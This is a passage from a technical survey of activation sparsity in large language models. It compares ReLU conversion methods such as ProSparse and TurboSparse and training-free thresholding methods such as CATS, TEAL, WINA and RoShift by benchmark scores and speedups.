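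Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens often activate the same neurons. In OPT-6.7B, about half of the neurons stayed inactive throughout the first 150 tokens of a text. If each token had activated a random 3% of neurons, only about 1% would have stayed inactive. This overlap helps with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The large model can skip any neuron that none of the drafted tokens activates. For drafts of 16 tokens, Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated a speedup of 1.27 times over ordinary speculative decoding.

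### A slowly rising penalty: ProSparse

With plain ReLU, about a third of Llama's neurons remain active. ProSparse reduces this by adding an L1 penalty to the training loss, which is the sum of the absolute activations in all MLP layers multiplied by a factor λ:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ|aᵢ|

The penalty pulls on every nonzero activation with the same strength, however small the activation is. Weak activations that do little for prediction therefore go all the way to zero. (Cetin and colleagues apply such a penalty from the start of training.)

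A strong penalty from the outset would change the model faster than it could adapt, so λ rises in stages. This is the schedule for Llama-2 7B:

| Training tokens so far (billions) | λ |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10.5 | 0 |
| 10.5 to 12.6 | 0.005 |
| 12.6 to 21.0 | rises to 0.05 |
| 21.0 to 25.2 | 0.05 |
| 25.2 to 33.6 | rises to 0.2 |
| 33.6 to 34.6 | 0.2 |

Each rise follows half a wave. If p is the fraction of the stage that is over, then

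λ = λ_start + (λ_end − λ_start) · (1 − cos πp) / 2

λ rises slowly at first, completing only 15% of its increase in the first quarter of a stage. With a constant λ of 0.1 and the same number of tokens, the model became about as sparse, but its average benchmark score was 36.3, compared with 38.5 under the gradual schedule.

The last value of λ largely determines how sparse the model becomes. For the 7B model, *ProSparse* gives the approximation

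sparsity in percent = 100 − exp(3.49 − 1.76 · λ^0.30)

which yields 79% for λ = 0.01, 84% for 0.05 and 89% for 0.2. When training is over, a final step sets every gate output below 0.01 to zero. This threshold shift raised the 7B model's sparsity from 88.1% to 89.3% and hardly affected its scores.

The finished 7B model scored 38.5 on average, compared with 38.0 for the original. The 13B model reached 88.8% sparsity and scored 44.9, up from 44.1. The claim of "comparable performance" is therefore true of the average, but individual skills changed more. Both models lost about three points on common-sense reasoning and made up for it elsewhere, especially in code, where the 13B model rose from 20.2 to 28.4. The 7B model's reading comprehension average rose slightly, but its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 76.0 to 62.5, while its score on TyDi QA, another question-answering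 test, rose from 36.8 to 59.8.

Sparsity also depended on the text. The 7B model had 84% of its neurons inactive on Wikipedia, 94% on chat data and 98% on one set of multiple-choice questions, so the possible speedup varies with what people use the model for.

With PowerInfer, the 7B model generated 16.3 tokens per second, 4.4 times as many as the original with llama.cpp. The 13B model was 4.5 times faster. A plain ReLU conversion of the 7B model with 67% sparsity was already 3.1 times faster, so the extra sparsity brought a fairly modest gain. This is partly because the predictor marked only 75% of neurons as inactive when 88% were. Even so, it missed 6.5% of the active ones. *ProSparse* does not name the computer. The original 7B model ran at 3.7 tokens per second, which at 16 bits means reading about 50 GB of weights per second. That is typical of CPU memory and far below what a GPU can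 do, so these speedups probably don't carry over to a model that fits entirely in GPU memory.

ProSparse also came with two GPU kernels that skip inactive neurons in the up and down matrices. They need no predictor and make no mistakes about which neurons are active, because the gate is computed in full. For the 7B model, they made multiplication by the up matrix 2.0 times faster and by the down matrix 1.5 times faster. For the 13B model, the speedups were 2.4 and 1.7 times.

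### ReLU on both branches: TurboSparse

Song, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Sparse*, noticed that all these conversions changed only the gate. The up projection still produced many negative numbers, and a neuron with a positive gate and a negative up projection counts as active. Their function, dReLU, applies ReLU to both:

aᵢ = max(0, gᵢ·x) · max(0, uᵢ·x)

Suppose a layer has four neurons with the following values:

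| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, before the activation function | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Up projection | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Activation with SiLU on the gate | 2.64 | −0.54 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| Activation with ReLU on the gate | 3.0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Activation with dReLU | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SiLU produces no zeros, ReLU on the gate produces two, and dReLU also zeroes neuron 3. If the signs were random, ReLU on the gate would give 50% sparsity and dReLU 75%. However, dReLU restricts the model, because its neurons can only add their value vectors to the output, whereas neurons with ReLU on the gate alone can also subtract them.

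Song and colleagues first tested whether this restriction hurts performance by training two models with 300 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. Perplexity was 28.45 with dReLU and 28.48 with SwiGLU. When they kept only the largest 10% of activations, perplexity rose to 29.19 with dReLU and 112.36 with SwiGLU. Both models were tiny and had little training, so their similar initial perplexities are weak evidence that dReLU would match SwiGLU in large models.

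Song and colleagues then converted Mistral 7B and Mixtral 47B. In Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of eight blocks called experts, and the model runs only two of them for each token. The further training used 150 billion tokens, about 1% of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Nearly three-quarters of this was web text, and the rest was mostly papers, books, code and mathematics. After that, they fine-tuned both models on instruction data that included mathematical word problems.

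In the converted Mistral, 90% of the MLP neurons were inactive. dReLU affects only the MLP, as *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) points out, so the model still used 2.5 of its 7 billion parameters for each token. In the converted Mixtral, 85% of the neurons within each expert were inactive. TurboSparse's headline figure of 97% also counts the six experts that the original model skips anyway.

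On a OnePlus 12 phone, the converted Mixtral with 4-bit weights generated 11.1 tokens per second using *PowerInfer-2* (2024), about 22 times as fast as the original model's 0.5 using llama.cpp. Sparsity alone cannot explain this gap, since Song and colleagues measured speedups of only 2.1 to 2.8 times on a desktop and a laptop using only the CPU. The weights take up about 24 GB, as much as the phone's entire memory, so llama.cpp probably spent most of its time fetching them from storage. PowerInfer-2 is built for models too large for a phone's memory, and sparsity helps it by reducing the number of weights it has to fetch. A phone with enough memory would show a much smaller difference.

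### What the conversions cost and gained

The scores below come from different sets of benchmarks, so they can be compared only within a row. The Falcon and Llama rows show results for stage one.

| Model | Further training | Sparsity | Average score | Speedup | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 30 billion tokens | 94% | 66.8 → 65.2 | not measured | none |
| Llama 7B | 30 billion tokens | 62% | 68.4 → 67.1 | not measured | none |
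| ProSparse, Llama-2 7B | 34.6 billion tokens | 89% | 38.0 → 38.5 | 4.4× | unnamed |
| ProSparse, Llama-2 13B | 134 billion tokens | 89% | 44.1 → 44.9 | 4.5× | unnamed |
| TurboSparse, Mistral 7B | 150 billion tokens | 90% | 61.6 → 63.7 | 4.6× | PC with RTX 2080 Ti |
| TurboSparse, Mixtral 47B | 150 billion tokens | 85% per expert | 69.3 → 71.8 | 3.4× / 22× | same PC / OnePlus 12 phone |

(The ProSparse speedups are for the versions without the final threshold shift, which PowerInfer did not support.)

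A company that has just pretrained a model can easily afford this training, but almost everyone else would find it expensive. ProSparse took about 10 days on eight A100 GPUs for the 7B model and 20 to 30 days on 32 for the 13B model. At the same rate, training a 7B model on 150 billion tokens would take about 350 GPU-days. Costs like these have led other researchers to methods that need no further training, such as the one in *R-Sparse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

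Conversion also complicates later fine-tuning. When ProSparse fine-tuned a sparse 1-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, it had to keep the L1 penalty on to prevent a considerable drop in sparsity. The λ that had worked before was too strong for this stage, and a fifth of it gave better scores.

### How much of the quality comes from the new data

Removing nine-tenths of the active neurons seems, oddly, to improve the models in the last four rows of the table. The obvious possible explanation is the further training. Any model might improve with 35 or 150 billion more tokens of well-chosen data, and that improvement could hide a loss from sparsity. Training the original dense model on the same data and comparing the results would test this.

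*ProSparse* comes close to this. Its team also converted Llama-2 7B to plain ReLU, with no penalty, on the same amount of training:

| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Sparsity | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | near 0% | 38.0 |
| Plain ReLU | 34.6 | 66.0% | 41.4 |
| ProSparse | 34.6 | 89.3% | 38.5 |
| Plain ReLU | 89.1 | 64.9% | 41.5 |
| ProSparse | 89.1 | 88.3% | 40.7 |

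The further training raised the score by 3.4 points even with the switch to ReLU, and pushing sparsity from 66% to 89% then lowered it by 2.9. With more tokens and a gentler schedule, the drop was 0.8 points. The data included code, chats and several large collections of questions and answers, which would help on benchmarks. ReluLLaMA, a separate plain ReLU conversion of the same model with about the same sparsity, scored 37.6. Even the ProSparse comparison lacks a SiLU model trained on the same data, which is needed to measure the full effect of sparsity. That model might have scored above 41.5, in which case sparsity lowers the score by more than these figures show.

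Song and colleagues report no such control for TurboSparse, and their gains look suspicious. Mixtral's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 58.9 to 68.5 after fine-tuning on mathematical word problems. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 48.6 to 56.6. On the other four leaderboard tests, Mixtral lost 0.8 points on average and Mistral lost 0.6, which is still a good result at 85% or 90% sparsity.

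Mirzadeh and colleagues used ordinary web text, which is less likely to inflate scores, and their models did get worse. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to compare models fine-tuned with different activation functions. Llama scored 35.1 with SiLU, 35.9 with GELU and just under 35 with ReLU, so ReLU lowered the score by about a point at most. Falcon scored between 26.4 and 27.9 with all three functions, which is too close to the 25 expected from guessing to measure the effect of ReLU.

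### Conversions since 2025

Lomeli and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, because their SiLU, ReLU and converted models all saw the same data from the beginning. Training with SiLU and switching to ReLU for the last 5% to 20% of the run produced about 80% sparsity, but the result was no better than a model trained with ReLU throughout. Mixing the two functions at random before the switch worked much better. At 3 billion parameters, the average scores were 51.5 for SiLU, 50.9 for the mixed model after its switch, and 48.6 for ReLU throughout. The mixed model's 0.6-point gap from SiLU is small, and with 90% sparsity it ran 1.65 times faster on a single CPU core. But the mixing has to be done during pretraining, so it doesn't help with a model that is already trained.

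For finished models, the best recent test is by Yin and Li (2026), in *SGA-Sparse*. They applied relufication to Llama-3.2 models with 20 billion tokens of further training and used top-k to fix sparsity at exactly 85%. They compared it with a method of their own that keeps SiLU, ranks the neurons by the absolute value of their gate outputs, and trains the whole model with only the top 15% active. These are the average scores on eight common-sense tasks:

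| Model | Original | Relufication | SiLU with top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 54.9 | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 62.6 | 59.8 | 60.8 |

Relufication lost about three points, and keeping SiLU was better at both sizes. This weakens the case for ReLU, because a model trained with a fixed limit on active neurons doesn't need an activation function that produces exact zeros. But the top-k version has to compute the gate in full, so at 85% sparsity it reduces MLP memory traffic by at most a factor of 2.3.

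New training data also affected Yin and Li's scores. After training on 30 billion tokens at 75% sparsity, their 1B model scored 67.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, up from 60.4 for the original model. Its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text, fell from 63.6 to 59.0. They did not train a dense model on the same tokens, so sparsity probably lowered the average score by more than the 0.2 points measured.

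At 85% sparsity and after 30 billion tokens of training, the loss grew with model size, from 0.8 points for the 1B model to 1.4 for the 3B model and 2.7 for Llama-3.1 8B. Yin and Li suggest that larger models may need more training to recover. If so, the compute needed to convert a model would grow faster than its size, because larger models also need more compute per training token.

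## Thresholding activations without retraining: CATS, TEAL and their successors

Converting a 7-billion-parameter model to ReLU can take hundreds of GPU-days. Setting the trained model's smallest activations to zero during inference, without changing its weights, takes far less compute. Each zeroed activation changes the output slightly, and how many a method can zero before the model gets noticeably worse depends on how well it chooses them.

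### CATS: a cutoff on the gate

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *CATS*, put a cutoff on the gate outputs of SwiGLU models. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on 500 pieces of web text and record the absolute gate outputs, |SiLU(gᵢ·x)|, in each MLP layer.
2. Set the layer's cutoff t at the chosen percentile of these values. For 50% sparsity, t is the median.
3. During use, compute the gate in full and mark the neurons whose absolute gate output is at least t.
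4. Load only the marked neurons' rows of the up matrix and columns of the down matrix.

Each layer gets its own cutoff, which then stays the same for every token. These are the average scores on eight tasks, most of them multiple-choice, without any further training:

| Model | Original | 50% sparsity | 70% | 90% | ReLU in place of SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69.9 | 68.9 | 67.1 | 43.7 | 32.3 |
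| Llama-2-7B | 65.9 | 64.3 | 61.4 | 47.6 | 35.3 |

The abstract describes the models at 50% sparsity as "within ~99%" of the originals, which slightly overstates the ratios of 98.5% and 97.6%. Replacing SiLU with ReLU without retraining leaves the models no better than guessing. One reason is that ReLU zeroes every negative gate output, including those near SiLU's minimum of −0.28, but keeps positive outputs that are much closer to zero.

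Lee and colleagues also report that perplexity rose by 1.1% for Llama and 1.2% for Mistral at 50% sparsity. But the reported perplexities are around 2.2, which is implausibly low for web text, so they are probably log-perplexities. The actual perplexity increases would then be about 2.3% and 2.7%, which is still small.

On a single L40S GPU serving one request, the MLP layer ran about 1.4 times as fast at 50% sparsity, close to the limit of 1.5 set by the bytes loaded. The kernel helped by using the list of marks directly, which avoids the delay of first collecting the positions of the active neurons. Across the whole model, Llama-2-7B generated 18% more tokens per second and Mistral-7B 21% more.

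CATS selects neurons by the size of their gate outputs alone, although a neuron's activation also depends on its up projection. In the four-neuron example used earlier to explain dReLU, the absolute gate outputs under SiLU are 1.76, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.13, so at 50% sparsity CATS keeps neurons 1 and 3. It drops neuron 2, even though that neuron's larger up projection gives it an activation of −0.54, about twice the size of neuron 3's −0.25.

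### TEAL: a cutoff on the input of every matrix

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) introduced TEAL, which also skips weights in the matrices that CATS leaves dense. A Llama-type transformer block has seven weight matrices: query, key, value and output in the attention layer, and gate, up and down in the MLP. Before each multiplication, TEAL sets small entries of the input vector x to zero so that the computer can skip the matching columns of the matrix. The extra ReLU in stage two of Mirzadeh and colleagues' conversion also creates zeros in a matrix's input. For a target sparsity p, TEAL picks the cutoff t so that a fraction p of the entries of x, measured on a sample of ordinary text, satisfy |xⱼ| ≤ t.

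This works because the entries cluster around zero. The inputs to the attention and MLP layers roughly follow a normal distribution, in which the half of the entries with the smallest magnitudes accounts for 7% of the sum of squares. Neuron activations, the inputs to the down matrix, look more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak. There the same half accounts for about 3%.

Some matrices tolerate more sparsity than others, so TEAL divides the total among the seven matrices of each block with a greedy search:

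1. Start with all seven matrices dense.
2. Try raising the sparsity of each matrix in turn, by a step that saves the same amount of memory traffic whichever matrix it is.
3. Measure how far each trial moves the block's output from the original.
4. Keep the raise that does the least damage, and repeat until the block reaches the target.

For Llama-3-8B, the search takes less than an hour on one A100. For Llama-3-70B, it assigned the highest sparsity in the MLP to the down matrix, followed by the gate matrix and then the up matrix.

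The table shows average scores on six tasks (including school mathematics and general knowledge) and speedups for a single request. Sparsity is measured as a share of all the weights in the blocks. Each pair of speedups is for the A6000 and the faster A100, in that order.

| Model | Original score | Score at 40% | Score at 50% | Speedup at 40% | Speedup at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 56.5 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 1.53× / 1.31× | 1.78× / 1.40× |
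| Llama-2-13B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 60.4 | 1.52× / 1.34× | 1.80× / 1.45× |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.1 | 66.2 | 63.4 | 1.42× / 1.25× | 1.63× / 1.33× |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.4 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 1.31× / 1.32× | 1.49× / 1.37× |

TEAL's headline speedups of 1.53 and 1.8 times were both measured with Llama-2 models on the A6000. Speedups at 50% sparsity were lower on the A100, at 1.33 to 1.45 times, partly because TEAL's kernel was 7% to 9% slower than the standard code there even with no activations skipped. All these gains shrink when the GPU processes many requests together.

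Liu and colleagues describe the loss at 40% to 50% sparsity as minimal, which is fair for Llama-2, but Llama-3-8B lost 1.9 points at 40% and 4.7 at 50%. Liu and colleagues note that quantization (storing weights in fewer bits) also harms newer models more, and that these models are trained on more text. Heavily trained models may have less spare capacity.

At 25% sparsity across the blocks, TEAL scored 67.7 on Llama-3-8B and CATS scored 64.2. At 40%, CATS failed completely, with a perplexity of about 76,000. The comparison puts CATS at a disadvantage because it can only skip up and down weights. To save 40% of all the weights in Llama-2-7B, it has to drop nearly 90% of the neurons, whereas TEAL can spread the same saving over seven matrices.

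### Dropping neurons and dropping coordinates

CATS drops neurons with small gate outputs, skipping both their up weights and their down weights. TEAL mostly drops coordinates, the individual numbers in the token's vector, so a TEAL model at 50% sparsity does not have half of its neurons inactive.

| Matrix | What its inputs are | What CATS skips | What TEAL skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | coordinates of the token's vector | nothing | columns of small coordinates |
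| Attention output | numbers from the attention heads | nothing | columns of small numbers |
| Gate | coordinates of the token's vector | nothing | columns of small coordinates |
| Up | coordinates of the token's vector | rows of dropped neurons | columns of small coordinates |
| Down | neuron activations | columns of dropped neurons | columns of neurons with small activations |

In Llama-3.1-8B, each token's vector has 4,096 coordinates. If TEAL zeroes half of them before the gate and up matrices, all 14,336 neurons still receive a value, computed from the remaining 2,048 coordinates. TEAL drops neurons only at the down matrix, which holds 27% of the transformer block's weights.

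Dropping coordinates therefore doesn't make a layer easier to interpret the way having fewer active neurons might. The coordinates are also somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the token's vector and adjusting the weights to match gives a model with different coordinates but the same output.

Dropping input coordinates is a reasonable choice if speed is the only goal. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues computed the gate in full, then made the up projection sparse either by dropping input coordinates or by dropping neurons with small gate outputs. Dropping coordinates caused a smaller error at every level of sparsity, because a neuron with a small gate output can have a large up-projection output.

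### Taking the weights into account: WINA

A small activation can still matter if the weights it multiplies are large. Dropping an input xⱼ removes the vector xⱼwⱼ from the output, where wⱼ is the matrix column that xⱼ multiplies. The length of this vector is |xⱼ| · ‖wⱼ‖. *WINA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scores each input by this length and keeps the k inputs with the highest scores. The column lengths ‖wⱼ‖ never change, so they need to be computed only once.

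Suppose the down matrix takes input from four neurons, and the budget allows two:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Length of its column in the down matrix | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Absolute activation × length | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Selecting by magnitude alone keeps neurons 1 and 2, while WINA keeps neurons 1 and 3. If the four columns are at right angles, the full output has length 4.05. Magnitude selection then drops neurons 3 and 4, which causes an error of √(2.5² + 0.4²) = 2.53, or 62% of that length. WINA drops neurons 2 and 4, which causes an error of √(1.0² + 0.4²) = 1.08, or 27%.

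Chen and colleagues prove that this choice is the best possible for a single matrix if its columns are at right angles to each other. Otherwise, the contributions of two neurons may point in opposite directions and cancel, so dropping both can do less harm than dropping one. The columns in a trained model are not at right angles, so WINA first applies a rotation that makes them so without changing what the model computes.

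In randomly initialised networks built to satisfy the condition, WINA's error at 50% sparsity was 2.70, against 4.86 for selection by magnitude. In real language models, its advantage over TEAL is much less clear. In *TopK-Guided*, Agarwalla and Lin (2026) measured scores of 63.3 for WINA and 61.9 for TEAL on Llama-2-7B at 50% sparsity, but 69.8 for both on Llama-3-8B. In *RoShift*, Song, Seo and colleagues (2026) also found WINA ahead on Llama-2-7B, but behind on four other models. TEAL had a small advantage in their test because its actual sparsity averaged 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points below the target. This difference in sparsity is probably too small to explain score gaps of up to 1.6 points, so the benefit of weight norms seems to depend on the model.

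### Dividing the sparsity among layers and tokens

TEAL's greedy search works within a block and gives every block the same total. Hou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ActTail*, set a separate budget for each matrix across the whole model, using only the weights and no sample text. They compute the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies different directions of its input. The density of the large eigenvalues roughly follows a power law, λ^(−α). A small α means a heavy tail, in which a few directions dominate. According to the theory behind ActTail, training produces heavy tails as a matrix picks up structure, so matrices with a small α should stay denser. The sparsity of a matrix is

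s = η · [ s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) · (α − α_min) / (α_max − α_min) ]

where s₁ and s₂ set the range, α_min and α_max are the smallest and largest values in the model, and η rescales everything to meet the overall target. A matrix halfway between the extremes gets a sparsity halfway between s₁ and s₂, before rescaling.

On Llama-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.11 when dense, ActTail lowered perplexity from 5.94 to 5.86 at 60% sparsity and from 9.35 to 8.09 at 70%, compared with a baseline that spread the sparsity evenly. The improvement was therefore tiny while the model still worked well, and grew only once sparsity had badly damaged it. This comparison doesn't test whether ActTail's budgets are better than those from TEAL's search.

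Paul, Yi and Yang (2026), in *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models*, return to CATS and change how it sets the cutoffs. Their method, SATS, measures the damage that a cutoff t does to the output y of an MLP layer. If ỹ is the output with the cutoff in place, the damage is

Err(t) = average of ‖y − ỹ‖ / ‖y‖

Every layer then gets the largest cutoff that keeps Err(t) within a common limit b, and a search finds the b that gives the desired average sparsity. Layers that tolerate thresholding better end up sparser, whereas CATS aims for the same sparsity in every layer. The last layer keeps its CATS cutoff because changing it damaged text generation disproportionately.

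When both methods dropped 43.9% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on seven tasks was 75.4 with CATS and 76.2 with SATS, compared with 77.1 for the dense model. SATS cut the gap to the dense model almost in half, but more than half of that gain came from one task, Winogrande. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was nearly the same, at 7.97 with CATS and 7.94 with SATS, compared with 6.77 for the dense model. SATS therefore looks like a modest improvement over CATS at most.

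Paul and colleagues also vary the sparsity from token to token. They run sample text through both the dense and the sparse model, and record how much worse the sparse one predicts what follows each occurrence of a token. They store the average for each vocabulary item in a table. During inference, the model looks up the current token and runs densely if its average is too high. The lookup takes almost no computation, but it ignores the token's context.

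With a fixed cutoff, the number of activations kept can vary somewhat from token to token. However, *Prox*, which also uses fixed cutoffs, notes that the actual sparsity can miss its target when the text differs from the calibration sample. Top-k always meets the target because it keeps the same number of activations for every token.

TopK-Guided combines the two. For each token, it finds the share ŝ of entries below the TEAL cutoff, limits it to a narrow band around the target s, and applies top-k with the result:

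s* = min(s + 0.01, max(s − 0.01, ŝ))

With 4,096 entries and a 50% sparsity target, top-k would always keep 2,048. If only 46% of a token's entries fall below the cutoff, TopK-Guided drops 49% and keeps 2,088. The method also gives each block its own sparsity budget, which is lower for blocks whose output changes a lot in a trial at a fixed sparsity. It scores inputs as WINA does.

At 50% sparsity, Agarwalla and Lin report average scores of 63.4 on Llama-2-7B and 70.0 on Llama-3-8B, only 0.1 and 0.2 points above WINA. At 70%, they report 57.9 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 55.3 for WINA, but the same model scored 73.9 at 30% sparsity, so few people would want to use it at 70%. Agarwalla and Lin counted the arithmetic saved but did not measure speed.

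### Shifting and rotating the activations first: RoShift

RoShift, from November 2026, changes the activations so that dropping half of them does less harm, whereas the methods above only aim to improve the choice of which ones to drop.

Its first step deals with an oddity of SiLU. A neuron's gate outputs often cluster around a value other than zero, such as −0.2. RoShift measures the median output mᵢ of each gate on sample text and subtracts it. Write h for the vector of gate outputs, SiLU(Gx), and m for the vector of medians. The MLP's output is then

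y = D( (h − m) ⊙ Ux ) + Cx, where C = D · diag(m) · U

The matrix C doesn't depend on the token, so an engineer can compute it in advance. The formula is exact until RoShift drops the neurons for which |hᵢ − mᵢ| is small.

Suppose a neuron's median gate output is −0.2, and a token gives it a gate output of −0.21 and an up projection of 2.0. Its activation is −0.42, all of which would be lost by setting it to zero. With the shift, the term Cx already supplies −0.2 × 2.0 = −0.40, so skipping the neuron loses only −0.02. RoShift therefore skips neurons whose gate outputs are close to their medians, which may not be close to zero.

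The second step is a rotation. For a matrix Q that rotates vectors without changing their length,

Wx = (WQᵀ)(Qx)

so the model can use Qx in place of x if it also uses WQᵀ in place of W. RoShift looks for a rotation that concentrates most of the output in a few coordinates. It rates a direction q by the variance of q·x multiplied by ‖Wq‖², which combines the size of the activation with the size of the weights, as WINA's score does. At 50% sparsity in Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the squared error in the output of the affected matrices from 2.1% to 0.7%. A rotation chosen from the activations alone reduced it to 1.3%.

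The rotation does not work inside the MLP, because SiLU acts on each neuron separately. RoShift therefore drops rotated coordinates at the query, key, value and gate matrices, and drops neurons at the up and down matrices. Song and colleagues compared the methods on 11 benchmarks at 50% sparsity:

| Model | Dense | TEAL | WINA | RoShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 45.9 |
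| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7 | 57.0 | 56.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3 | 70.5 | 69.0 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4 | 73.5 | 71.9 | 74.9 |

RoShift loses about half as much as TEAL. Most of the improvement comes from the shift. When every matrix in Llama-3.1-8B had the same sparsity, plain top-k scored 52.4. Adding weight norms raised the score to 53.0, and adding the rotation too raised it to 54.3. Adding only the shift to plain top-k raised it to 58.6, and the full method scored 60.4.

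For Llama-3.1-8B at 50% sparsity, RoShift made decoding 1.59 times faster on an RTX 5090, and the largest speedup among the five models was 1.72 times. These figures include the time spent on the extra matrices, as well as the time saved in the final layer, which turns the model's output into word scores and which TEAL leaves dense. The sparsity in the table leaves out the arithmetic that the extra matrices add, so RoShift's lead would be somewhat smaller at equal computation. The extra matrices also raised peak memory use by 29%, which is a drawback on the personal devices for which such methods are mainly intended.

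### How much sparsity models tolerate

These papers use different benchmarks and sparsify different things, which makes it hard to say how much sparsity a given model can take. Szatkowski and colleagues measured this in the same way for 13 models from three families. Their top-p rule keeps the fewest entries whose absolute values add up to at least a share p of the total:

smallest set S such that Σ |vᵢ| over S ≥ p · Σ |vᵢ| over all entries

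The absolute values of the six activations 3.0, −0.2, 0.6, 1.4, −1.1 and 0.1 add up to 6.4. With p = 0.8, the absolute values of the kept entries must add up to at least 5.12. The two largest give 4.4 and the three largest give 5.5, so the rule keeps three, for a sparsity of 50%. The rule needs no calibration text, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but it isn't designed to be fast.

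They then lowered p step by step and recorded the critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy, averaged over nine tasks. The table lists critical sparsity in percent for models before instruction tuning. For the last column, they applied the rule to the inputs of all three MLP matrices, much as TEAL does.

| Model | Neuron activations | Gate outputs | MLP input | All matrix inputs |
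|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 23 | 29 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59 | 29 | 35 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69 | 42 | 43 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 53 | 51 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 27 | 28 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 26 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 28 | 37 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47 | 17 | 42 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50 | 26 | 40 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71 | 40 | 39 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61 | 37 | 48 | 52 |
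| Qwen2.5 14B | 72 | 48 | 47 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 40 | 54 | 59 |

Neuron activations tolerate the most sparsity in every model, but without a predictor, this sparsity saves work only in the down matrix. Gate outputs, which CATS uses, tolerate no more sparsity than the MLP input in most of these models. The gate outputs in Llama 3.1 8B tolerate 28% sparsity, which agrees well with the results of Paul and colleagues, in which CATS kept 99.4% of that model's average score at 26% sparsity and 97.8% at 44%. By this standard, the popular target of 50% sparsity is too high for CATS on a model of that size.

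Larger models generally tolerate more sparsity. The trend is clearest in Gemma, whose width and depth grow evenly with size. Llama's tolerance rises only slightly with size, and Qwen's rises unevenly, with the 3B model ahead of the 7B and the 14B ahead of the 32B. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute this to uneven changes in width and depth across the Qwen models. They also found that activations in larger Gemma and Llama models spread over a smaller fraction of the available dimensions, which fits the idea that larger models have more redundancy. TEAL's results also fit the trend. At 50% sparsity, Llama-3-70B lost about two points and Llama-3-8B lost nearly five.

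They infer that frontier models will become sparser as they grow. This is plausible but goes well beyond the data, which stop at 32 billion parameters and include only one model family whose sparsity rises steadily with size. The trend may also hold only at moderate sparsity. When Yin and Li trained models to use 15% of their neurons, the larger models lost more performance.

Critical sparsity also depends on the model's training and the task. Instruction tuning raised critical sparsity for neuron activations from 74% to 84% in Gemma 3 27B, but lowered it from 71% to 60% in Qwen2.5 3B. It also varied widely between tasks, so a cutoff that is safe for one task may be too aggressive for another. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore argue against calibrating cutoffs on sample text, and recommend applying simple rules to the inputs of the matrices.

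They put the practical speedup from these methods at about 1.3 to 1.5 times. Speculative decoding can reach 4 times with no loss of quality, so they see activation sparsity as an addition to such techniques.

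## Top-k built into pretraining: Spark Transformer and Gemma 3n

Developers can impose far more sparsity on a new model than on a finished one, because the new model's weights adapt to it from the first step of training. Chong You and colleagues at Google did this with Spark Transformer, a version of the open model Gemma-2 2B in which about 8% of each MLP layer's neurons are active for any token. They kept the original's parameter count, training procedure and data (about 2 trillion tokens), so comparing the two models shows fairly directly how much the changes reduce capability.

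The design has to solve two problems. Selecting the largest activations is slow on the chips that train language models, and evaluating every neuron in full before dropping any saves little at inference.

### Why top-k slows down training

During training, top-k has to run for every token in every MLP layer. Sorting m numbers takes on the order of m log m steps, most of them comparisons, while AI chips get their speed from multiplying matrices. JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, therefore has an approximate top-k operator for TPUs. The user sets a recall target, which is the share of the true top k that the operator should find. Chong You and colleagues found that even with a 50% target, this operator made training more than 10 times slower than training without top-k.

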